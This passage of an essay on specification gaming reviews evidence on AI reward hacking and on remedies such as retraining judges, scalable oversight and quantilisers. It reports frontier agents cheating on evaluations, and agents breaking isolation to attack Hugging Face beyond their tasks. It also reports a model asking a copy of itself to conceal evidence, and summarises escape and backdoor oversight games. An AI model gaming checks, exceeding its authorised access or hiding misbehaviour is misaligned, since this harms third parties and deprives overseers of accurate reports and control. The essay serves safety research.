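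Even this overstates how much clearer instructions would help in practice, because the researchers had planted the exploit and so could name it. A user usually doesn't know which exploits exist.

In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of traits that could make AI systems hard to control. They asked whether each study actually measured the trait, covered all of it, and produced results that would hold outside the experiment. They rated the evidence for reward hacking "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence and doesn't mean that reward hacking is unlikely.

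Uuk and colleagues based this on two studies, from 2024 and 2025. In the 2024 study, researchers trained language models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to game, and the models then tampered with their own reward in a task they hadn't seen before. They did so less than 1% of the time, but further training intended to stop the tampering didn't eliminate it. In the 2025 study, reasoning models gamed a chess task. Uuk and colleagues doubt that either experiment shows how readily models would behave this way in ordinary use, and none of the 19 studies got a high rating for how well its results would apply elsewhere.

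They stopped looking for studies in August 2025, so they didn't rate the newer experiments, most of which have the same weakness. Planting a solution file next to a Wordle game is a good way to count cheating, but it doesn't show how often an agent would cheat on a task someone gave it for a real purpose.

### Frontier agents in 2026

Better evidence on that question comes from testing the most advanced models on long, realistic tasks, but cheating has made those tests harder to interpret. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated so often that the result depended mostly on how METR scored the cheating:

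| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Outside the reliable range |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure may understate what Sol can do, because it might have solved some of the tasks honestly if it had tried. Counting cheating as success gives Sol credit for work it didn't do. When METR excluded the cheating attempts, it had no data for several of the most informative long tasks, because every attempt at them involved cheating. That fits the finding that agents cheat more on harder tasks.

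METR detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. But Sol wasn't clearly the most capable of them. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, Sol was roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos under METR's usual rule. METR also warns that the cheating rate can depend on the prompts and the wording of the tasks.

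Sol was not the first model to cause this kind of trouble. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* studied the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. According to Secure AI Now's summary of the findings, *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, 16% of successful runs on the hardest evaluation tasks involved cheating. Counting those runs as genuine successes would have overstated what the agents could do without cheating.

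Developers' own reports show that models sometimes cheat on tasks, but without comparable rates they can't show whether the problem is growing. Anthropic has reported how often its Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 models exploited realistic coding tasks. As Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues point out, it gave few details and didn't release the tests, so nobody else can run them on rival models. R&D World reports that OpenAI acknowledged "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results" in its system card for GPT-5.6, the safety report that accompanied the model.

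The most serious known case began in July 2026, when OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether AI can exploit known weaknesses in software. The agents included copies of GPT-5.6 Sol and of an unreleased model that OpenAI describes as highly persistent. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of those then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

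Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying what had happened. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they conclude that the attack seemed mainly intended to find out how the benchmark's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers. The agents that first looked for a way to cheat usually had impossible tasks, because the benchmark's creators hadn't realised that some of the weaknesses couldn't be exploited in the way the tasks required.

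Within hours of making contact, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers the benchmark asked for without doing the tasks. They didn't submit these answers right away because they believed the scoring program would also check whether they had found each one in the intended way. They spent most of their later effort trying to get around that check. But METR understands that OpenAI had never implemented the check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

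The agents therefore had a fairly accurate idea of what the benchmark's designers wanted, and used it to work out what they would have to fake. Some also recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their assigned tasks, but joined in anyway. Better understanding should reduce gaming when the cause is a system misreading its instructions, but these agents already understood theirs well enough.

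The episode also resembles Arbital's account of patches that push a system towards the next loophole. Believing they faced a stricter test led the agents to attempt something far more ambitious and more harmful than submitting a false answer. This gives some support to the difficulty claim, because the check might have stopped a weaker agent, but these agents tried to get round it.

It is still a single incident, and METR didn't compare these agents with weaker ones on the same tasks. Several kinds of capability were also involved at once, since the agents had more reach than anyone intended and together did things that no single agent could have. METR also relied heavily on AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable, to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts.

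Future models may cheat less often in tests like these, but METR warns that they might have learned to avoid detection rather than improved. METR was somewhat reassured that Sol's misbehaviour was so obvious, because if OpenAI can detect and report this much, it would probably notice something worse. The incidents that OpenAI shared with METR included attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR says that ordinary testing before a release can't distinguish a model that has stopped cheating from one that hides it, because outside testers would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

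## Can specifications keep pace, or must optimisation be limited?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to get past a check that OpenAI had never implemented, so one stricter check might not have stopped them. Developers could keep improving a specification as long as the systems optimising for it keep improving, or they could limit how hard those systems optimise so that an imperfect specification is good enough.

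### Retraining the judge

Developers can improve a scoring model by training it on outputs that it wrongly scores highly. They optimise against the current version, have people judge the highest-scoring results, add those judgements to the training data, and repeat the process. A GAN's discriminator improves in much the same way, but people don't have to label its images, because the training program tracks which ones are real.

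Christiano relies heavily on this kind of retraining. He agrees that a system which optimises hard will produce inputs unlike any its scoring model has learned from, but he expects developers to keep training the model on those inputs. This should limit the total number of mistakes the model makes as the inputs change. He acknowledges that this isn't enough if a single mistake can be disastrous, as it might be if the system dismantled the process for correcting its mistakes.

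Developers can also enlarge the scoring model or collect more data for it. Both helped in experiments by Gao and colleagues, but the limit that Aouad and colleagues proved suggests that collecting the data could become expensive as searches grow.

Adversarial training searches for a model's mistakes in advance instead of waiting for an optimiser to find them. The 2024 essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes an experiment that shows why this might be necessary. Justin Gilmer and colleagues trained a network to distinguish points on two high-dimensional spheres, one slightly larger than the other. After a million examples, it made no errors on 10 million random test points. Yet it assigned some points on each sphere to the other. A scoring model could likewise pass every random test its developers had time to run and still fail when an optimiser searches for its mistakes.

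### Would more computing power remove the flaws?

Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about this in 2018. Yudkowsky called the exploitable irregularities in a trained network "squiggles". He expected networks trained by anything like current methods to agree with human labels on most inputs, but to keep squiggles that a powerful intelligence could find. He thought no feasible amount of extra computing power would remove them.

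Christiano's best guess was that classifying every slightly altered image correctly takes a larger network and more data than classifying most images correctly. He thought adversarial training would probably work with enough of both. He compared the problem to encryption. Writing a sound encryption program is hard, but once programmers have one, they can keep messages safe from faster computers by increasing a security setting. Christiano thought there was at least a one-in-three chance that alignment would turn out like this, and believed Yudkowsky was at least 90% confident that it wouldn't.

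Both positions are compatible with the difficulty claim, since each allows that a stronger optimiser needs a more accurate specification. They differ over what developers need in order to produce one. If Christiano is right, developers mostly need more computing power and data, whereas Yudkowsky thought they would need new ideas.

Christiano also thought that a system wouldn't have to match human judgement exactly. It could leave a wide margin around anything irreversible, and he hoped this would be much easier to learn than a full account of what people want. Another participant doubted that avoiding catastrophes could be a separate, simpler task for a system trying to do something as big as preventing nuclear war. Many small decisions might go wrong in the same way without any one of them looking catastrophic.

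Later results on images somewhat favour Christiano. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* reports that Aleksander Madry and colleagues used adversarial training on a classifier of handwritten digits, then searched for changes that would still fool it. Successful changes now erased part of the loop of a 9, for example, so that it looked like a 4 or a 7, whereas before the training they had looked like random noise. The essay combines this with Gaziv's finding that changes which fool robust classifiers often fool people too, and tentatively concludes that more computing power may remove the squiggles. It also confirms that robustness generally takes a larger network, as Christiano had expected.

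That conclusion dates from 2024, and the essay's author claims no expertise. Madry and colleagues warned that their classifiers were still vulnerable to some other attacks. Their experiments also limited how much an attacker could change each image, whereas an AI agent trying to raise its score could take any action available to it.

Wei Dai, a longtime participant in AI alignment debates, raised a related objection to the essay. Adversarial training needs a definition of which attacks are possible and a correct label for every example an attack produces. Researchers can supply both for images by assuming that a photograph of a dog still shows a dog after a slight change to every pixel. Nobody has a similar rule for plans or states of the world, where one small difference might matter enormously. Developers could ask people to label each example, but that would be slow and expensive, and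 people can be fooled too.

This objection is strongest when people can't check the results, as with the AI that hacks every sensor. It is much weaker when correct labels are easy to get, as with software that counts the turtles in a picture.

### Can AI help judge AI?

If human judges are too slow or too easy to fool, other AI systems could help them. This is a form of *scalable oversight*, which means supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. But the system being judged may learn to exploit its AI judges as well. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) rates this risk as high for scalable oversight and for training against a learned reward model, because both reward the system for exploiting its judge. It rates the risk lower for imitation, which gives a system little reason to do so. The article describes these ratings as subjective.

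Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how well weaker language models oversee stronger ones. They used four games, in which an overseer plays against a model that is trying to get past it:

- In Debate, two models argue for different answers, and the overseer decides which is right.
- In Mafia, a group of villagers tries to work out which player is secretly eliminating the others.
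- In Backdoor Code, one model hides malicious behaviour in a program and the overseer inspects the code.
- In Wargames, a model describes how it would escape from a fictional AI company, a monitor describes how it would stop the escape, and a third model decides what happens.

The researchers gave each model Elo ratings, the system used in chess. An overseer rated G beats an opponent rated H with probability

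1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

so a player rated 400 points higher should win ten games out of eleven. They then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, which they took from a public leaderboard where people vote on chatbots' answers.

In three of the games, general ability helped the overseer more than it helped the opponent. The exception was Backdoor Code, where stronger models were more likely to write a backdoor that worked, but were no better at hiding a working one.

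Developers might use a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Each step is easier than a single large jump, but every step has to succeed. Suppose each point of general ability adds one point to a player's rating, and the rules favour the overseer enough for it to win half its games against a model 400 points more able. If that gap were split into two steps of 200 points, the formula above implies that each would succeed 76% of the time, so both would succeed 58% of the time. Three steps would do slightly worse than two. If the rules didn't favour the overseer at all, a single 400-point step would succeed 9% of the time and two 200-point steps only 6%.

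Engels and colleagues estimate that, for a total gap of 400 points, a chain would succeed 51.7% of the time in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. The rates are lower for larger gaps. Even the rates at 400 points fall far short of the standards Engels and colleagues cite for other dangerous technologies, such as the American limit of one core-damage accident per 10,000 years for a nuclear reactor.

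These numbers shouldn't be taken as forecasts. Describing an escape is different from carrying one out, and people would often find the hidden backdoors obvious. The Debate result is the most encouraging, but it assumes that the two debaters really oppose each other, when advanced models might cooperate to deceive the judge. The leaderboard also measures ability imperfectly, because people may vote for answers they like rather than for the more capable model. The finding that oversight gets harder as the gap widens is more likely to hold, and it gives developers a reason to improve their overseers along with the systems they oversee.

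AI might also help by doing some of the research. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an Anthropic study published in August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 try to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in other models, including deception, reward hacking and caving in to a user's mistaken beliefs. For each one, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, proposing and testing training methods and building on one another's results.

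For each failure, the agents tried to raise a combined score on three to five benchmarks. The researchers measured what share of the gap between the original score and a perfect one a method closed on each benchmark, then took the geometric mean of those shares. If a method closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks but made no progress on a third, the ordinary average would be 53%, but the geometric mean would be zero. So the agents couldn't succeed by improving only the easiest benchmarks.

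For each failure, the best-scoring method also improved results on another benchmark the agents never saw. Methods the researchers selected for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and reduced bad behaviour in nearly all of a set of conversations simulated with the auditing tool Petri. When agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise. This is good evidence that a broader specification can withstand optimisation better than a narrow one.

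The researchers also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety, covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers 20%. But Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison gave the agents an advantage. The human researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas. Each of the agents' results was also the best of about 150 attempts, so some of their lead was probably luck.

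The models the agents corrected were also small, with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. In another experiment, agents improved models of 32 and 72 billion parameters, but they optimised directly for Petri's scores, so Petri could no longer serve as an independent check.

A more basic limit is that Chen and colleagues chose failures that already had public benchmarks. The agents got better at satisfying specifications that people had written, and other people had to make sure those specifications measured the right thing. The study also relied on hiding the test questions from the agents and having a separate model read their code for shortcuts. The researchers regard automation as safer here than on problems where flawed human judgement might let errors through, but those are the problems where a stronger optimiser most needs a better specification.

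Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave agents a problem closer to that one, which was to find ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The researchers say that the agents outperformed humans. If such methods keep working as models improve, specifications could improve nearly as fast as optimisers. Neither study ran long enough to show whether they will.

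### Stopping early and staying close

Developers who can't improve a specification fast enough can instead optimise less. In *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe early stopping and KL penalties as the two usual remedies for over-optimised image generators, and note a lack of statistical evidence about how well either works.

Early stopping means ending the optimisation before quality falls, as Black and colleagues did by looking through saved versions of their models. The best-of-n formula that Gao and colleagues fitted suggests that stopping too soon sacrifices little of the improvement. If the gold score peaks at 32 draws, stopping at 8 still gives about 91% of the maximum improvement. But developers need to know roughly where the peak is, and they can't tell from the proxy score, which keeps rising. They need people or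 a better measure to judge the results, which makes early stopping less useful for tasks whose results are hard to judge.

KL penalties have had mixed results. One helped preserve image quality in Flow-GRPO, but another did no better than early stopping in experiments by Gao and colleagues. *Catastrophic Goodhart* showed that such penalties can fail completely if a proxy's errors are heavy-tailed.

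Zhang and colleagues propose another remedy, which rewards a generator at every denoising step and periodically resets the most active parts of the network that estimates those rewards. They report less over-optimisation, but they measured it with scoring models they hadn't optimised for, which may share the training reward's flaws.

### The quantiliser

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed a stricter kind of limit in 2015. Her *quantiliser* starts with a base distribution, such as the actions a person would be likely to take. It ranks these actions by proxy score, then picks one at random from the top fraction q, favouring those the person would take more often. When q is 1, the quantiliser imitates the person. As q approaches zero, it approaches a system that always picks the highest-scoring action the person might conceivably take.

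A quantiliser discards the lower-scoring outputs and scales up the probabilities of the rest until they add up to 1. If D(a) is the probability of output a under the base distribution, and Q(a) is its probability under the quantiliser, then

Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q

Let c(a) be the harm that output a does, which can't be less than zero. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all outputs gives

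Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a)c(a)

The quantiliser's expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. This holds whatever mistakes the proxy makes, because the proxy does not appear in the inequality. With q = 0.01, expected harm can rise at most 100-fold, so if a person would cause a disaster once in a million attempts, the quantiliser would cause one at most once in 10,000. It reaches that limit only if all the disastrous actions are among the top 1% by proxy score.

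A KL limit gives much weaker protection because it restricts the average change in probability, not the change for each output. A quantiliser with q = 0.01 has a KL divergence of up to ln 100, or 4.6 nats, from its base model. If the base model does something once in a billion attempts, a model limited only to the same KL divergence could do it in about a quarter of its attempts, whereas the quantiliser would do it at most once in ten million.

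Best-of-100 selection has the same guarantee as this quantiliser. Its winner is one of 100 ordinary draws, so its expected harm can't exceed the expected total harm of all 100. But the quantiliser gets slightly higher proxy scores. If proxy scores follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the top 1% average 2.67 and the best of 100 draws averages 2.51. As *When to use quantilization* explains, Taylor proved that no method can get a higher average proxy score than the quantiliser without making some output more than 100 times as likely as it is in an ordinary draw.

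*How Useful Is Quantilization For Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) quantifies the trade-off in choosing q. If the proxy leaves out harm that averages k under the base distribution, and leaves out no benefits, the quantiliser's true performance is at least its average proxy score minus k/q. The table uses the same bell curve and sets k at 0.01.

| q | Average proxy score | Most harm the proxy could overlook | Guaranteed performance |
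|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.1 | 1.7 |
| 0.025 | 2.3 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| 0.01 | 2.7 | 1 | 1.7 |
| 0.001 | 3.4 | 10 | −6.6 |

The guarantee is best at a q of about 0.025. Optimising much harder, by lowering q, makes the guarantee worthless. Actual performance might still be good with a smaller q, but nobody could promise it.

The guarantee also disappears if the proxy can miss unlimited benefits as well as harms. The base distribution might then look acceptable on average only because rare, very good actions offset terrible ones, and the quantiliser might discard the good ones. Carey shows that only pure imitation has a guaranteed minimum in this case. Adding a reward for imitation to the proxy isn't a safe substitute, because the system can still settle on a single action that does huge harm the proxy misses.

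Carey tested quantilisers in three simulations, using recordings of people playing. In the first, a car between two hills was supposed to reach a finishing line, but the proxy rewarded how far right it was. In the second, a one-legged robot was supposed to hop forwards, but the proxy rewarded leaning forwards. The third was a pinball game in which the proxy was the score, and the designers didn't want the player to trap the ball between two bumpers.

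Agents that used reinforcement learning to maximise the proxy gamed all three tasks, and the quantilisers did better by the designers' standards. But quantilisers clearly beat simple imitation only in the hopping task, with q at 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including pinball, the only task where they had a theoretical guarantee. The theory assumes exact sampling from the top fraction of the base distribution, but these quantilisers had to learn that fraction from a limited number of recordings. The top 1% of the 380 pinball games, for example, is only about four games.

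A quantiliser's safety is also limited by its base distribution. In the earlier example, one in a hundred of a model's programs was a lookup table, and lookup tables always got the top scores. A quantiliser with q = 0.01 would pick a lookup table every time. Quantilisers protect people from behaviour that is rare in the base distribution, but not from cheating the model already does regularly.

Repeated decisions also weaken the protection. If an agent quantilises each of ten decisions with q = 0.1, a sequence of actions can become ten billion times as likely as it was under the base distribution. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) lists repeated games among the situations that ordinary quantilisers handle badly. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions and gives an efficient algorithm for computing the resulting policy.

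### Can a limited optimiser do anything new?

Staying close to the base distribution keeps a system's outputs typical, and Leo Gao considers this a fatal flaw in a planner. He thinks most good futures would look strange to people today, so a system that avoids strange outcomes would avoid those too. Because nobody can predict outcomes perfectly, the limit would in practice apply to plans, and would rule out any plan very different from what people have done before.

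The quantiliser's arithmetic supports him, because its limit applies equally to rare cures and rare disasters. Suppose a base distribution would propose a cure for some disease once in a billion attempts. With q = 0.01, a quantiliser would propose it at most once in ten million. Developers could make the cure much more likely by setting q at one in a billion, but the guarantee would then allow a billion times as much harm as the base distribution causes.

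Limiting optimisation may reduce performance only modestly on more ordinary work. If a model already writes a good program once in a hundred attempts, and the proxy can identify it, mild selection is enough to find it. Better learning can also improve the base distribution. But in the comparisons by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, the reinforcement learning that developers use to make models more capable also made them game their instructions more, so staying close to a more capable base model may be less safe.

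Cannell proposed retraining a planner on its own simulated plans, which would make once-unusual plans typical. He pointed out that people don't seem to have much trouble planning for strange futures, and he expected developers to test the system in a simulation before letting it act in the world.

But retraining would also weaken the quantiliser's guarantee with every round. If the planner copies the top tenth of its plans each time, expected harm could grow up to tenfold per round, or ten-billion-fold over ten rounds. To rule out growth in the worst case, developers would have to find and remove at least 90% of the harm after each round, including harm from plans unlike any people had judged before.
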